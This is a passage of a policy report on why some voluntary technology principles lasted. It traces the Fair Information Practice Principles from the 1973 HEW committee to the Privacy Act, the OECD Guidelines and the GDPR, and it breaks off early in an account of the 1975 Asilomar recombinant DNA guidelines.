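# Why some voluntary technology principles lasted for decades and most faded

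## What soft law is and what it means for it to last

Soft law consists of written expectations about conduct that no government directly enforces. It includes principles, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, voluntary standards and company pledges. The term comes from international law, where governments often sign declarations that they don't want to be legally bound by. Writers on technology policy have since applied it to texts from companies, universities and professional societies. A few such texts have shaped conduct for decades. Privacy principles from the 1970s became part of statutes, biologists still work under rules that developed from a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, and network operators follow norms that no legislature wrote. Most soft law has not had such lasting influence. Explaining the difference first requires defining what counts as soft law and what counts as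 lasting.

The legal scholar Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual working definition of soft law: an instrument that sets out substantive expectations but is "not directly enforceable by government". Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, which Marchant wrote with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, defines it in nearly the same words. The word "directly" matters because outside bodies can use their own powers to enforce such an instrument indirectly. A funder can withhold a grant from a laboratory that ignores a code, and a consumer-protection agency can pursue a company for deceiving the public about its own promises. Some insurers made risk management a condition of liability cover for nanotechnology.

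Some international lawyers reject the idea of soft law. Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010) quotes Prosper Weil's verdict that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Thürer's *Soft Law* (2009) describes them as "more than just policy statements but less than law in its strict sense". Weil has a point about courts, since a judge must decide whether a text is binding. Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) grants this but observes that negotiators can make a commitment tighter or looser in several ways before signing. The negotiators' view is more useful for a study of influence, because a text that no court would apply can still change what people do.

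### The edges of the category

Hard law means a binding statute, regulation or treaty that a court or agency can enforce. Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued in June 2026, is a borderline case. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes the order as letting AI companies choose whether to give the federal government their most capable unreleased models for assessment, up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order rules out any compulsory licence. It counts here as soft law because what it asks of companies is voluntary, even though the order itself is an official act.

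A technical standard fixes a measurement, format or procedure, often so that products from different makers work together. Manufacturers don't need persuading to follow a standard that makes their plugs fit the sockets. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, is a harder case because it concerns how an organisation should govern itself. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* classes it as soft law. That seems right, since a firm gains little from governing itself well merely because its competitors do, and so needs some other reason to adopt the standard.

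Ethics statements declare values, but many set no specific expectations for anyone. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from an expert group that the European Commission appointed, show that such statements can be hard to distinguish from soft law. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, proposes three tests: whether the text binds, who issued it, and whether it has legally relevant effects, such as guiding the interpretation of existing rules or serving as a precursor to new ones. On the strictest view of authorship, only states and intergovernmental bodies can make soft law, which would exclude companies and probably expert panels. The EU guidelines easily pass the test of effects, since Pasqua traces the transparency and accountability requirements of the EU's 2024 AI Act back to them. This report uses the broad view of authorship because the strict one would leave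 out much of what governs technology in practice.

A private contract binds its parties because a court will enforce what they agreed. Firms also sign letters of intent, which look like contracts but, as Guzman and Meyer note, often create no legal duty. These letters resemble soft law in that respect, but each concerns one deal, while soft law usually addresses a whole class of actors. Soft law can also harden, which means that its content becomes part of statutes, contracts, funding conditions or court decisions. For example, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) write in *The Concept of Legalization* that the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples become legally binding once a loan agreement incorporates them.

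### Degrees of softness

*The Concept of Legalization*, by Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and three co-authors, sets out a scheme with three dimensions, each of which can vary independently of the others.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds. It ranges from unconditional duties, through escape clauses and promises to "endeavor", to an express denial of any intent to create a legal duty. Precision is how clearly a rule specifies conduct. It ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to rules so vague that nobody could tell whether an act complies. Delegation is the authority the parties give someone else to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. It ranges from courts to plain political bargaining.

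Abbott and colleagues place several international texts on these scales, with only two values for each dimension apart from a "moderate" for weaker forms of delegation:

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WTO agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
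| Agenda 21, a UN programme on environment and development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The two ozone texts show why a single scale from soft to hard would mislead. The Vienna Convention is a binding treaty, but most of its commitments are general exhortations. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which made the rules precise while still delegating little. The Helsinki Final Act is close to the reverse of the Vienna Convention: its signatories made clear that it was no treaty, yet they wrote it in fairly specific terms. (Abbott and colleagues call it "moderately precise" in their discussion, so the "high" in the table is a rounding.)

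Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. Shaffer and Pollack follow Abbott and Snidal, for whom it begins as soon as any one of the three dimensions weakens, which would make the Vienna Convention soft. Guzman and Meyer keep the older test, under which only non-binding texts are soft. The older test fits the definition above better, and the three dimensions then describe how soft a non-binding text is.

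Precision and delegation also interact. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, uses very general words to forbid conspiracies in restraint of trade, and American courts have worked out case by case what those words cover. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no court or agency has that job, the actors a vague norm applies to usually interpret it themselves. For example, a company may promise to develop a technology "responsibly" and alone decide what the word means.

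### Why technology attracts soft law

The usual explanation is that technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it, which is known as the pacing problem. AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* cites a US intelligence forecast that the time to develop, deploy and retire a technology is "moving from decades to years and sometimes faster". Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* concludes that voluntary frameworks supply governance where there would otherwise be none. Both institutions favour light regulation, so the pacing problem suits their case, but writers who want binding rules describe the same delay. Liu, who argues for turning voluntary frameworks into statute, cites the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025. By September 2026 it had not reached a Senate floor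 vote.

Jurisdiction is a separate difficulty. AI spans many industries and the remits of many agencies, and Marchant points out that no existing regulator is responsible for some of the concerns it raises, such as technological unemployment. National borders divide authority further, but a laboratory in one country and a company in another can adopt the same voluntary code.

The people who understand a new technology best are mostly those building it, and agencies often lack the staff or the closeness to industry to match their knowledge. Soft law brings these developers into the drafting, but it also lets them write the expectations they will later have to meet, which is a problem if their interests differ from the public's.

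These reasons explain well why soft law came first, but less well why it would remain the only form of governance. In January 2019 Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time", except perhaps after a disaster. The EU adopted its AI Act five years later.

### Why organisations sign

Brookings notes that no government can fine a signatory for breaking a voluntary promise, so such a programme depends on its participants' incentives. Those incentives differ a good deal.

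The simplest reason to choose soft law is coordination. When everyone gains from following the same rule and it matters less which rule, a published text gives them one to settle on, and Guzman and Meyer expect them to comply without any threat. They add two subtler reasons, both about states. The first is that breaking a treaty damages the violator's reputation and may provoke retaliation, and no one else gains as much as the violator loses. Hard law deters more breaches, but each breach that still happens causes a greater net loss, so parties that expect some breaches anyway may be better off with a softer promise. The second is that soft law is easier to amend. When nobody knows whether today's rule will suit tomorrow's circumstances, a soft text allows a state to depart from it with few consequences and perhaps draw the others towards a better rule.

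Companies also address their principles to customers, employees and investors. Pasqua lists reputation among the main supports of voluntary AI frameworks, alongside public scrutiny and internal governance, and Marchant warns of "whitewashing", where a code makes a problem look under control when it is not. Companies may also want to head off regulation. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, adopted AI principles that accept a responsibility to go beyond existing law and also promote "voluntary, industry-led, consensus-based standards". Firms hoping to keep legislators away would likely use that wording, but so would firms that sincerely think such standards work better, so readers cannot infer the motive from the text alone.

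The remaining reason is conviction. Scholars whom Shaffer and Pollack call constructivists hold that negotiating and applying a shared text changes what participants believe they ought to do. A signatory that joins for appearances may end up with staff who take the commitments seriously.

How long a promise lasts should depend on why it was made. Abandoning a coordination rule hurts whoever abandons it. A promise made for the sake of reputation holds only while somebody is watching, and one made to forestall a statute loses its purpose once the statute becomes less likely.

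### Five things that "lasting" can mean

People who call a set of principles long-lived may have any of these in mind:

- The text survives, in that an organisation still publishes or maintains it.
- Its vocabulary survives in later texts and in the way practitioners describe their work.
- Its content hardens.
- People comply, meaning that they do what it prescribes, for whatever reason.
- Harm falls below the level that would have prevailed without it.

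Accounts of success most often skip the step from compliance to its effect on harm. Raustiala, in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance from effectiveness in a passage that Shaffer and Pollack quote. Compliance only "identifies a conformity between the rule and behavior", while effectiveness is a claim that the rule caused a change. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers on a road normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would achieve perfect compliance but change nothing, whereas a vague sign reading "drive slowly" might slow them down.

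The Obama administration published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 as a voluntary blueprint and promised to work with Congress to make it law. A draft bill followed in 2015. Industry said it would block innovation, advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress introduced it. The blueprint is still available to read, but the effort to make it law ended with that draft.

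The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, also as voluntary guidance. In 2016 federal auditors adopted its categories for their metrics. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were applying it, and Liu explains that agencies that did badly risked their IT budgets. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave firms a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes followed this or another recognised framework. The framework therefore scores high on survival, vocabulary and hardening, even though it remains voluntary for most private companies. None of this is evidence that breaches became rarer or less damaging, which is much harder to establish.

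Survival is the weakest of the five, and research on international organisations suggests how weak. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, the political scientist Julia Gray (2018) studied 70 economic organisations, each with a secretariat, from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the others, she compared trade among the members with the amount that a gravity model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She called organisations "zombies" if they stayed active while their members traded less than predicted. She classed about 52 per cent of the sample as alive, nearly 38 per cent as zombies and around 10 per cent as dead.

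Her opening example is the Arab Maghreb Union, which five North African states founded in the late 1980s. It stalled within four months but kept holding meetings until Libya refused the rotating presidency in 1994. It did not meet in full again until 2012. One widely used dataset records it as simply existing throughout.

The zombie figure may be too high because it judges secretariats by trade alone, which is a rough gauge of what they achieve. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade liberalisation, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what Gray describes as Africa's most effective peacekeeping infrastructure. The death rate also depends on the sample. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than one-third of the intergovernmental organisations that have existed since 1815 have died. Neither figure covers documents with no organisation behind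 them. A dormant organisation still costs its members money, but a document has no rent or salaries to pay, so its continued existence on a website is even weaker evidence of influence. Some documents are never published there at all. South Korea's government began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007, and Marchant reports that no final version had appeared online twelve years later.

Dormancy is not always failure, though. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that a quiet organisation can preserve legal authority and institutional memory at low cost until its members want them again. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which coordinated Marshall Plan aid from 1948, had little left to do by the late 1950s but kept meeting. In 1961 its members turned it into the OECD, which adopted one of the most influential sets of AI principles in 2019. Gray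 also argues that a busy organisation may produce many outputs with little substantive effect.

In this report, a text has lasting influence if it still affects laws, institutions or conduct at least ten years after its adoption, and the sense of "lasting" must be stated with each claim. The ten-year threshold is a convention. It allows time for the initial publicity to fade and for many of the original signatories to leave office, but it can miss texts whose influence takes longer to appear. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a statement of aspirations in 1948, and the binding covenant that spelled out its civil and political rights was adopted only in 1966.

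As of December 2026, the cutoff is December 2016. Nearly all soft law on AI is more recent, including the 23 principles that researchers agreed at the Asilomar conference centre in 2017 and the OECD's principles of 2019. Such texts can only be judged on early signs: whether a legislature has borrowed their content, whether an organisation still revises them, and whether a funder or customer insists on them. These signs can mislead. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights had a president's support and a draft statute three years after its launch, but it still faded.

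## Principles that became law: the Fair Information Practice Principles

The Fair Information Practice Principles are a short set of rules for organisations that keep records about people. Under these rules, a record keeper should be open about its files, let people see and correct what it holds on them, and keep to the purpose for which it gathered the data. An American advisory committee wrote the best-known early version in 1973. The privacy consultant Gellman (2014) notes in *Willis Ware's Lasting Contribution to Privacy* that reports from such committees tend to have little effect, often because the problem has stopped being urgent before the committee finishes. The 1973 report led to an American statute the following year, and most countries now have data protection laws that draw on the same ideas.

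### A committee that changed its mind

The committee belonged to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which ran many computerised record systems. The department's secretary, Elliot Richardson, asked the members what harm such systems might do and which safeguards might prevent it. Frances Grommers, a physician, chaired the committee until January 1973, and Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, chaired it when it reported. The members included two state legislators, a union official, the law professor Arthur Miller and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

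Most committee members probably felt no urgency when they first met in spring 1972, according to the preface of HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Some expected that better access controls would prevent any trouble. They changed their minds slowly, after hearing more than 100 witnesses from over 50 organisations.

The committee struggled most to define privacy for records, which are useless unless somebody reads them. Alan Westin, the leading American writer on privacy, had defined it as people's claim to decide what others learn about them. The committee thought this one-sided, because an organisation and the person in its files usually share the record's purpose. So neither should control it alone, yet organisations commonly behaved as if they did. The committee based its five principles on what it called "mutuality", the idea that people should have a part in deciding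 what a record contains and who may use it.

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must have a way to prevent an organisation from using or sharing information for a purpose other than the original one without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct or amend a record that identifies them.
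- Any organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on such records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted these principles to become law. It asked Congress for a Code of Fair Information Practice with criminal penalties for violations and a right for individuals or groups to sue for damages. It decided against a federal licensing agency, which it expected to be complicated, costly and short of public support. Until Congress acted, the committee wanted federal agencies to apply the safeguards by administrative order, and it urged everyone else to adopt them "by whatever means are appropriate". The principles were soft law because there was no statute yet, but the committee had already written them in a form that a legislature could use.

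A British committee, Sir Kenneth Younger's Committee on Privacy, had published a similar list the year before. Hansard (1972), the record of debates in Parliament, dates its report to 12 July 1972. The report's ten safeguards, which HEW summarised in an appendix, required a specific purpose for each set of data, along with accuracy, security and a way for people to learn what a file said about them. Some went further than the American five. Record keepers were to collect only the minimum they needed, decide in advance how long to keep it, and take care when coding value judgements. The Younger Committee thought the draft bills of the time were too restrictive for the threat it saw, so it urged the computer industry to adopt the safeguards voluntarily. The British Computer Society put them into a professional code, though only about a third of the country's computer professionals belonged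 to the society. The American committee had read reports from Britain, Canada and Sweden, so the similarity between the lists is not evidence that the groups reached the same answer independently.

### From advice to statute and treaty

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the HEW report among the more significant influences on it. The Act covers only federal agencies, although the HEW committee had wanted rules for business too. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) describes this limit as a compromise between Congress and the Ford White House that left the private sector to a new Privacy Protection Study Commission. The commission reported in 1977, but no general privacy law for business followed.

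The principles meanwhile moved to Paris. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, had first taken an interest in data flows and privacy in 1969. It held a seminar in 1974 and a symposium in 1977, then set up an expert group under the Australian judge Michael Kirby. The result was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), which is not legally binding. Its authors worried about privacy, but also about the damage to trade if every country restricted the export of personal data in its own way. The Guidelines contain eight principles:

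- Collection limitation: there should be limits to what organisations collect, and they should obtain it lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent.
- Data quality: data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date.
- Purpose specification: the organisation should state its purposes no later than the moment of collection.
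- Use limitation: it should not use or disclose the data for other purposes without consent or legal authority.
- Security safeguards: it should take reasonable precautions against loss, unauthorised access and misuse.
- Openness: people should be able to find out what data exist, what they are for and who controls them.
- Individual participation: people should be able to obtain the data about them in intelligible form and challenge errors.
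- Accountability: whoever controls the data must answer for following the other seven.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, moved from non-binding principles to a binding treaty within a decade. It issued principles for data banks in the early 1970s. SCL's *The Right of Oblivion, Data Culling and Conservation* recounts that one of these called for rules on how long a data bank may keep information. In 1981 the Council opened for signature Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on data protection, which required each country that joined to put similar principles into its domestic law.

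The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive obliged all 15 member states to pass matching laws. It went well beyond the OECD text by requiring extra safeguards for data on matters such as health and religion, and independent authorities with power to audit and punish record keepers. It also gave people a right to learn the logic behind certain automated decisions. The legal scholar Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, calls these requirements the high-water mark of substantive legal protection for information privacy.

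In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, was encouraging websites to post privacy policies, and in 1998 it told Congress what a policy should contain. The FTC's *Fair Information Practice Principles* (1998) reduced the earlier codes to five principles, which were notice, choice, access, security and enforcement, and called notice "the most fundamental principle". A second report in 2000 dropped enforcement.

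The OECD reviewed its Guidelines from 2010 to 2013 and kept all eight principles. It added practical duties, such as running privacy management programmes within organisations and notifying authorities of serious security breaches. The EU replaced its directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes Article 5 of the GDPR as a codification of the fair information principles. The article covers lawfulness, fairness and transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy, storage limitation, security and accountability. Most of these have clear counterparts in the OECD's eight. Storage limitation is closer to the Younger list and the Council of Europe's early principles than to HEW's five.

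### One principle in successive wordings

The rule against new uses appears in almost every version, but it has not always meant the same thing.

| Text | Status | When an organisation may put data to a new use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HEW report, 1973 | Advice to government | With the person's consent, unless a law specifically provides otherwise |
| Privacy Act, 1974 | Statute for US federal agencies | With consent or under listed exceptions, including a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose |
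| OECD Guidelines, 1980 | Non-binding recommendation | If the new purpose is not incompatible with the old one, the person consents or the law authorises it |
| *Fair Information Practice Principles*, 1998 | Advice to Congress and business | If the company has offered consumers a choice |
| EU directive, 1995, and GDPR, 2016 | Binding law | If the new purpose is not incompatible with the one specified at collection |

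The important change from the 1973 principle to the OECD's wording was the idea of compatibility. Under the 1973 principle, a clinic that collected addresses to send appointment letters would have to ask its patients before using the addresses for a survey. Under the OECD's wording, it need not ask if it decides that the survey is not incompatible with sending the letters. The clinic makes that judgement itself, though a regulator or court may later disagree.

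The FTC's version has no compatibility test. Under it, companies should give people a choice about any use beyond the transaction at hand, but that choice can be opt-out, so someone who never reads the notice agrees by default. European law kept a limit on further use that applies whether or not people read the notice, and made public authorities responsible for enforcing it.

Later statutes have combined a firm rule with ways around it. Brazil's data protection law prohibits processing that is incompatible with the purposes people were told about. According to the IAPP, another article lets a company rely on its own "legitimate interest" to use data for a purpose it never specified and nobody authorised, although other provisions limit this. Legislators in Brazil and Europe therefore use the same terms as the 1973 committee but disagree with it about when consent is necessary.

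### Why the principles survived

The principles lasted partly because they depend little on the technology of their day. None of the five mentions a device, whereas the HEW report's definition of "computer-accessible" data lists magnetic drums and punched cards and would need rewriting now. The committee also thought that its recommendations could sensibly cover paper files. The OECD attributes its Guidelines' adaptability to their concise, "technology-neutral" language. But general wording can't be the whole explanation, because many forgotten codes were at least as general.

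Early enactment helped more, because the Privacy Act gave agencies a legal duty to follow the principles while the HEW report was still new. The principles therefore no longer depended on the committee, which had finished its work. Agencies then had to explain the duty to their own staff. The US Navy's information office (DON CIO) was still telling readers in *Fair Information Practices* (2010) that the Act rests largely on the 1973 practices. According to Cate, the HEW report and the study commission's work also played a significant role in drafting the OECD Guidelines.

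The OECD continues to maintain the Guidelines through a committee of member governments, which monitors them and reports on whether they need revision. For the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines* (2021), 28 member countries and three others answered a questionnaire. All 31 had privacy legislation and had set up an enforcement authority or were doing so. The members overwhelmingly saw no need to change the Guidelines themselves, and the OECD scheduled the next report for 2026.

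Those answers are better evidence that the principles survived than that they influenced legislation. More than half of the 28 members apply the GDPR, which requires such laws and authorities regardless of what the OECD recommends. The United States also counts as having privacy legislation, although it has no comprehensive federal statute. The reviews did keep one agreed wording in circulation. Without them, legislators in the 2010s would have had to choose between a 1980 document that nobody had re-examined and various newer lists.

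Trade gave governments the strongest incentive to turn the principles into law. A government that protects personal data at home has reason to stop companies from sending the data to a country without such rules. If it does, firms in that country lose business and have a reason to ask their own government for a law. The OECD Guidelines create a mild form of this incentive, because they provide that members should not restrict transfers to a country that substantially observes the Guidelines.

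Britain is an example. The Younger Committee's safeguards were available for voluntary adoption from 1972, but progress towards a general law was slow. In March 1977, the Home Secretary was asked which of the committee's recommendations were in force. He pointed to a right of access to credit-reference files and to preparations for a future data protection agency (Hansard, 1977). A second inquiry, the Lindop Committee, recommended legislation in 1978. The government finally introduced a bill after signing Convention 108, which it could not ratify without a statute.

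*The Data Protection Bill* (1983), a Conservative Research Department briefing for the governing party's politicians, made a commercial argument for legislation. It argued that without a law, other countries could well refuse to send personal data to Britain, and companies that relied on such transfers would move abroad. The bill itself put similar pressure on other countries by allowing a new Data Protection Registrar to forbid transfers to those outside the Convention. The briefing shows that the governing party treated access to foreign data as a reason to legislate, but it also mentions public unease about computers and doesn't establish how much each motive counted.

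The 1995 directive turned this into a general rule that companies could send personal data out of the EU only if the receiving country's protection was "adequate". The EU could therefore refuse access to those who ignored its norms. Canada already had a voluntary privacy code, which the Canadian Standards Association had adopted that year and modelled on the OECD Guidelines. Companies could have their compliance certified at three levels, the highest of which involved on-site audits. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* (1997), a guide that the advocacy group later updated, reports that Canada codified the code in a statute that took effect in 2001. The statute made the code's ten principles, which had been voluntary, binding on firms.

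Mondaq's *International economic organisation OECD publishes revised guidelines on the protection of privacy* put the number of countries with such laws at nearly 99 in 2013. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, who keeps a running survey, counted 162 by early 2023. Not all of that growth is due to the principles or to trade, since computers raised similar worries everywhere. The United States also shows that gatekeepers have limits. It has a large market of its own and has regulated privacy sector by sector, with separate laws for matters such as credit reports and video rentals.

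### What shrank along the way

Fred Cate argues that the principles lost their substance as they spread, which would make their spread matter less. In his account, the principles of the 1970s and early 1980s combined procedures, such as consent and access, with duties that bound record keepers whatever the individual wanted, such as keeping data accurate and secure. Regulators and legislators then reduced the principles to procedures. Under the FTC's approach, a website could collect anything it liked as long as its notice was accurate.

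Cate gives several reasons why this fails to protect people. Many never see the notices or ignore them. Those who read them find vague or technical language and often have no real alternative. Choice can also be a nuisance or make the data useless. American credit agencies updated the average credit report four times a day, so asking for consent each time would be absurd. If borrowers could remove their bad debts, the reports would be worthless to lenders.

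His main statutory example is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which regulates financial companies. It requires a bank to send customers a privacy notice every year even if nothing has changed. Customers get one choice: they can opt out of some transfers of their data to outside companies for marketing. Enforcement also depended on privacy notices. Until 2005, when companies disclosed that thieves and accidents had exposed tens of millions of records, American regulators had dealt with poor security only where a notice had promised something better.

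Cate would keep notice and choice for some purposes but rely mainly on rules that forbid specific harmful uses. He advised a policy centre at a large law firm, and he emphasises what the existing laws cost businesses. His evidence about the texts is strong, because anyone can compare the FTC's list with the OECD's. His claim that privacy is no better protected is harder to support, because it requires a comparison with what companies would have done without the principles. The chapter's examples of useless notices don't provide that comparison. But the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which had no stake in lighter rules, reached a similar view of American practice. It judged that companies had not built the strongest principles, including limits on secondary use, into their daily work.

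Woodrow Hartzog, another American legal scholar, defended the principles in a 2017 essay, *The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices*. He concedes that they were designed for large databases, so they offer little help when people expose one another on social media or when designers steer users into giving up information. He would still keep them, because regulators, companies and courts around the world use them as a common language, and he would add other rules to cover what they miss. IAPP largely agrees, granting that the criticisms have merit but noting that legislators continue to build on the principles.

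These positions overlap, since most of Cate's examples concern notice and choice, and he too wants to recover the broader original principles. They differ over whether the survival of the framework prevents something better. Cate thinks regulators became so attached to notice and choice that they failed to develop alternatives. That fits the American record but not the European one. The EU kept the old principles and added independent authorities, rules on automated decisions and, under the GDPR, large fines. The longer list seems to have left room for stronger rules, which the shortened list of notice and choice crowded out.

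### Did they last because they ask for little?

Governments and companies may have accepted these principles so readily because the principles restrict them so little. The 1973 committee acknowledged that its formula could not determine in advance which data an organisation may record. A company can build an enormous file on everyone and still comply with all five principles if it announces the file, lets people inspect and correct it, uses it only for the stated purposes and keeps it secure.

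Ozer, who founded a technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, studied the committee's archives and thinks the suspicion is right. Several members wanted limits on collection. Some noted that people with little money had little choice but to give information to the agencies they depended on. Others pointed out that notice and disclosure under an existing law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, were already failing to protect people. Miller did not expect such safeguards to make people as powerful as the institutions that kept files on them, but he hoped to stop the gap from widening. There are no transcripts of the final meetings, so the reasons for the choice are uncertain. Ware later said he had looked for solutions that "could be accepted by the real world".

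Ozer compares the principles with a stronger text from the same period. In November 1972, 62.9 per cent of California's voters approved a constitutional right to privacy that applied to both government and business and aimed to stop them from stockpiling unnecessary information. The right remains in the constitution despite its strictness, but no federal law ever copied it. In 1994, in a case about drug tests for college athletes, the California Supreme Court made claims against private bodies much harder to win.

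That comparison supports the view that modest demands helped the principles become American law. The federal government was among the largest keepers of personal records, and it would have been far less likely to pass an act requiring it to stop collecting them. Modesty explains less well what happened abroad. The European versions became stricter from 1981 to 2016, and they also became more widely imitated because access to European data depended on them. Even the original proposal was not modest about enforcement, since it included criminal penalties.

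Flexibility probably mattered as much as leniency. A government could endorse use limitation and then decide for itself which uses counted as compatible. Many soft-law texts allow this kind of freedom, which makes them easier to keep and harder to enforce. Gellman's *Fair Information Practices* (2013), a history of the principles, warns that the name may be turning into a "generic trademark" for privacy principles of any standard, so the name can last longer than the substance. Anyone who cites the principles as a success needs to say which list they mean, because the OECD's eight have had a lasting influence on the content of laws, while the FTC's four mostly changed what companies put in their notices.

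### Federal databases and AI training

In 2025 opponents of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration team that sought access to databases across the federal government, relied on the Privacy Act in court. They objected that people had given information to one agency for one purpose and officials now wanted it for others, a complaint close to the committee's third principle. A federal judge blocked the team's access to Social Security records, but in June the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued. Ozer considers the Act inadequate from the start and says the dispute exposed two faults in particular, the routine-use exception and weak enforcement. Even so, without the Act the challengers would have had only the 1973 report to cite, and no court would have blocked access on that basis.

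AI training puts a different strain on use limitation, because developers want as much data as they can get and much of it comes from people who supplied it for another purpose. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, point out that purpose limitation and data minimisation do restrict companies that want to reuse old data to train new systems. They expect the effect to be limited, partly because the principles are based on the assumption that collecting data is legitimate as long as the collector follows fair procedures. Individual rights are also poorly suited to the harm, because one person's request to correct a record does nothing about the risks to society as a whole from models trained on the data of millions.

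A German case from May 2025 shows how much room the law leaves. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Many of the posts were years old, written by people who could not have had AI training in mind. The court refused, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest, given that users had been able to object. The opt-out thus served much the same purpose as it had for American websites in 1998, though here a court had first weighed the company's interest against those of its users.

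The members that told the OECD in 2021 not to change the Guidelines also wanted more guidance on applying them, and the same report already described AI and large-scale data analysis as a challenge to existing privacy laws. King and Meinhardt propose a more basic change, in which companies would collect personal data only from people who have opted in. That would reopen the question of what organisations may collect, which the 1973 committee discussed but left out of its five principles.

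## Guidelines tied to research funding: the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

HEW, the department that commissioned the 1973 privacy report, also contained the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. In 1976 NIH issued safety guidelines for experiments that join DNA from different organisms. Molecular biologists had asked for them after pausing some of their work and meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. NIH made following the guidelines a condition of its grants, and still requires it fifty years later. Congress never wrote them into law, although it had done so with the privacy principles.

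### How biologists came to stop their own experiments

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from more than one source, often from different species. They learned to do this in the early 1970s with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so a piece it cuts from one organism's DNA will attach to a piece it cuts from another's. A researcher can splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene, and it may also make the protein the gene encodes. Manufacturers now produce insulin this way.

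The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop, and Robert Pollack, who taught there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the step that would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975 and had to deal with most of what followed, traces the later controversy to that call in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

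The worry spread in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal summer meetings for specialists. Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Somebody called out that researchers could now combine any DNA. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, the remaining participants agreed in about half an hour on a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. They also decided to publish it.

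The Academy put Berg in charge of a response. He met a few colleagues for one day in April 1974, and in July they published an open letter, since known as the Berg letter, with four recommendations:

- Scientists throughout the world should voluntarily put off two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
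- They should weigh carefully any plan to link animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or of viruses that infect bacteria.
- NIH should set up an advisory committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

Many researchers protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first in the history of science. The request to NIH mattered more in the long run because it made an organisation with money and a permanent staff responsible for the rules before anyone had written them.

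### Three and a half days at Asilomar

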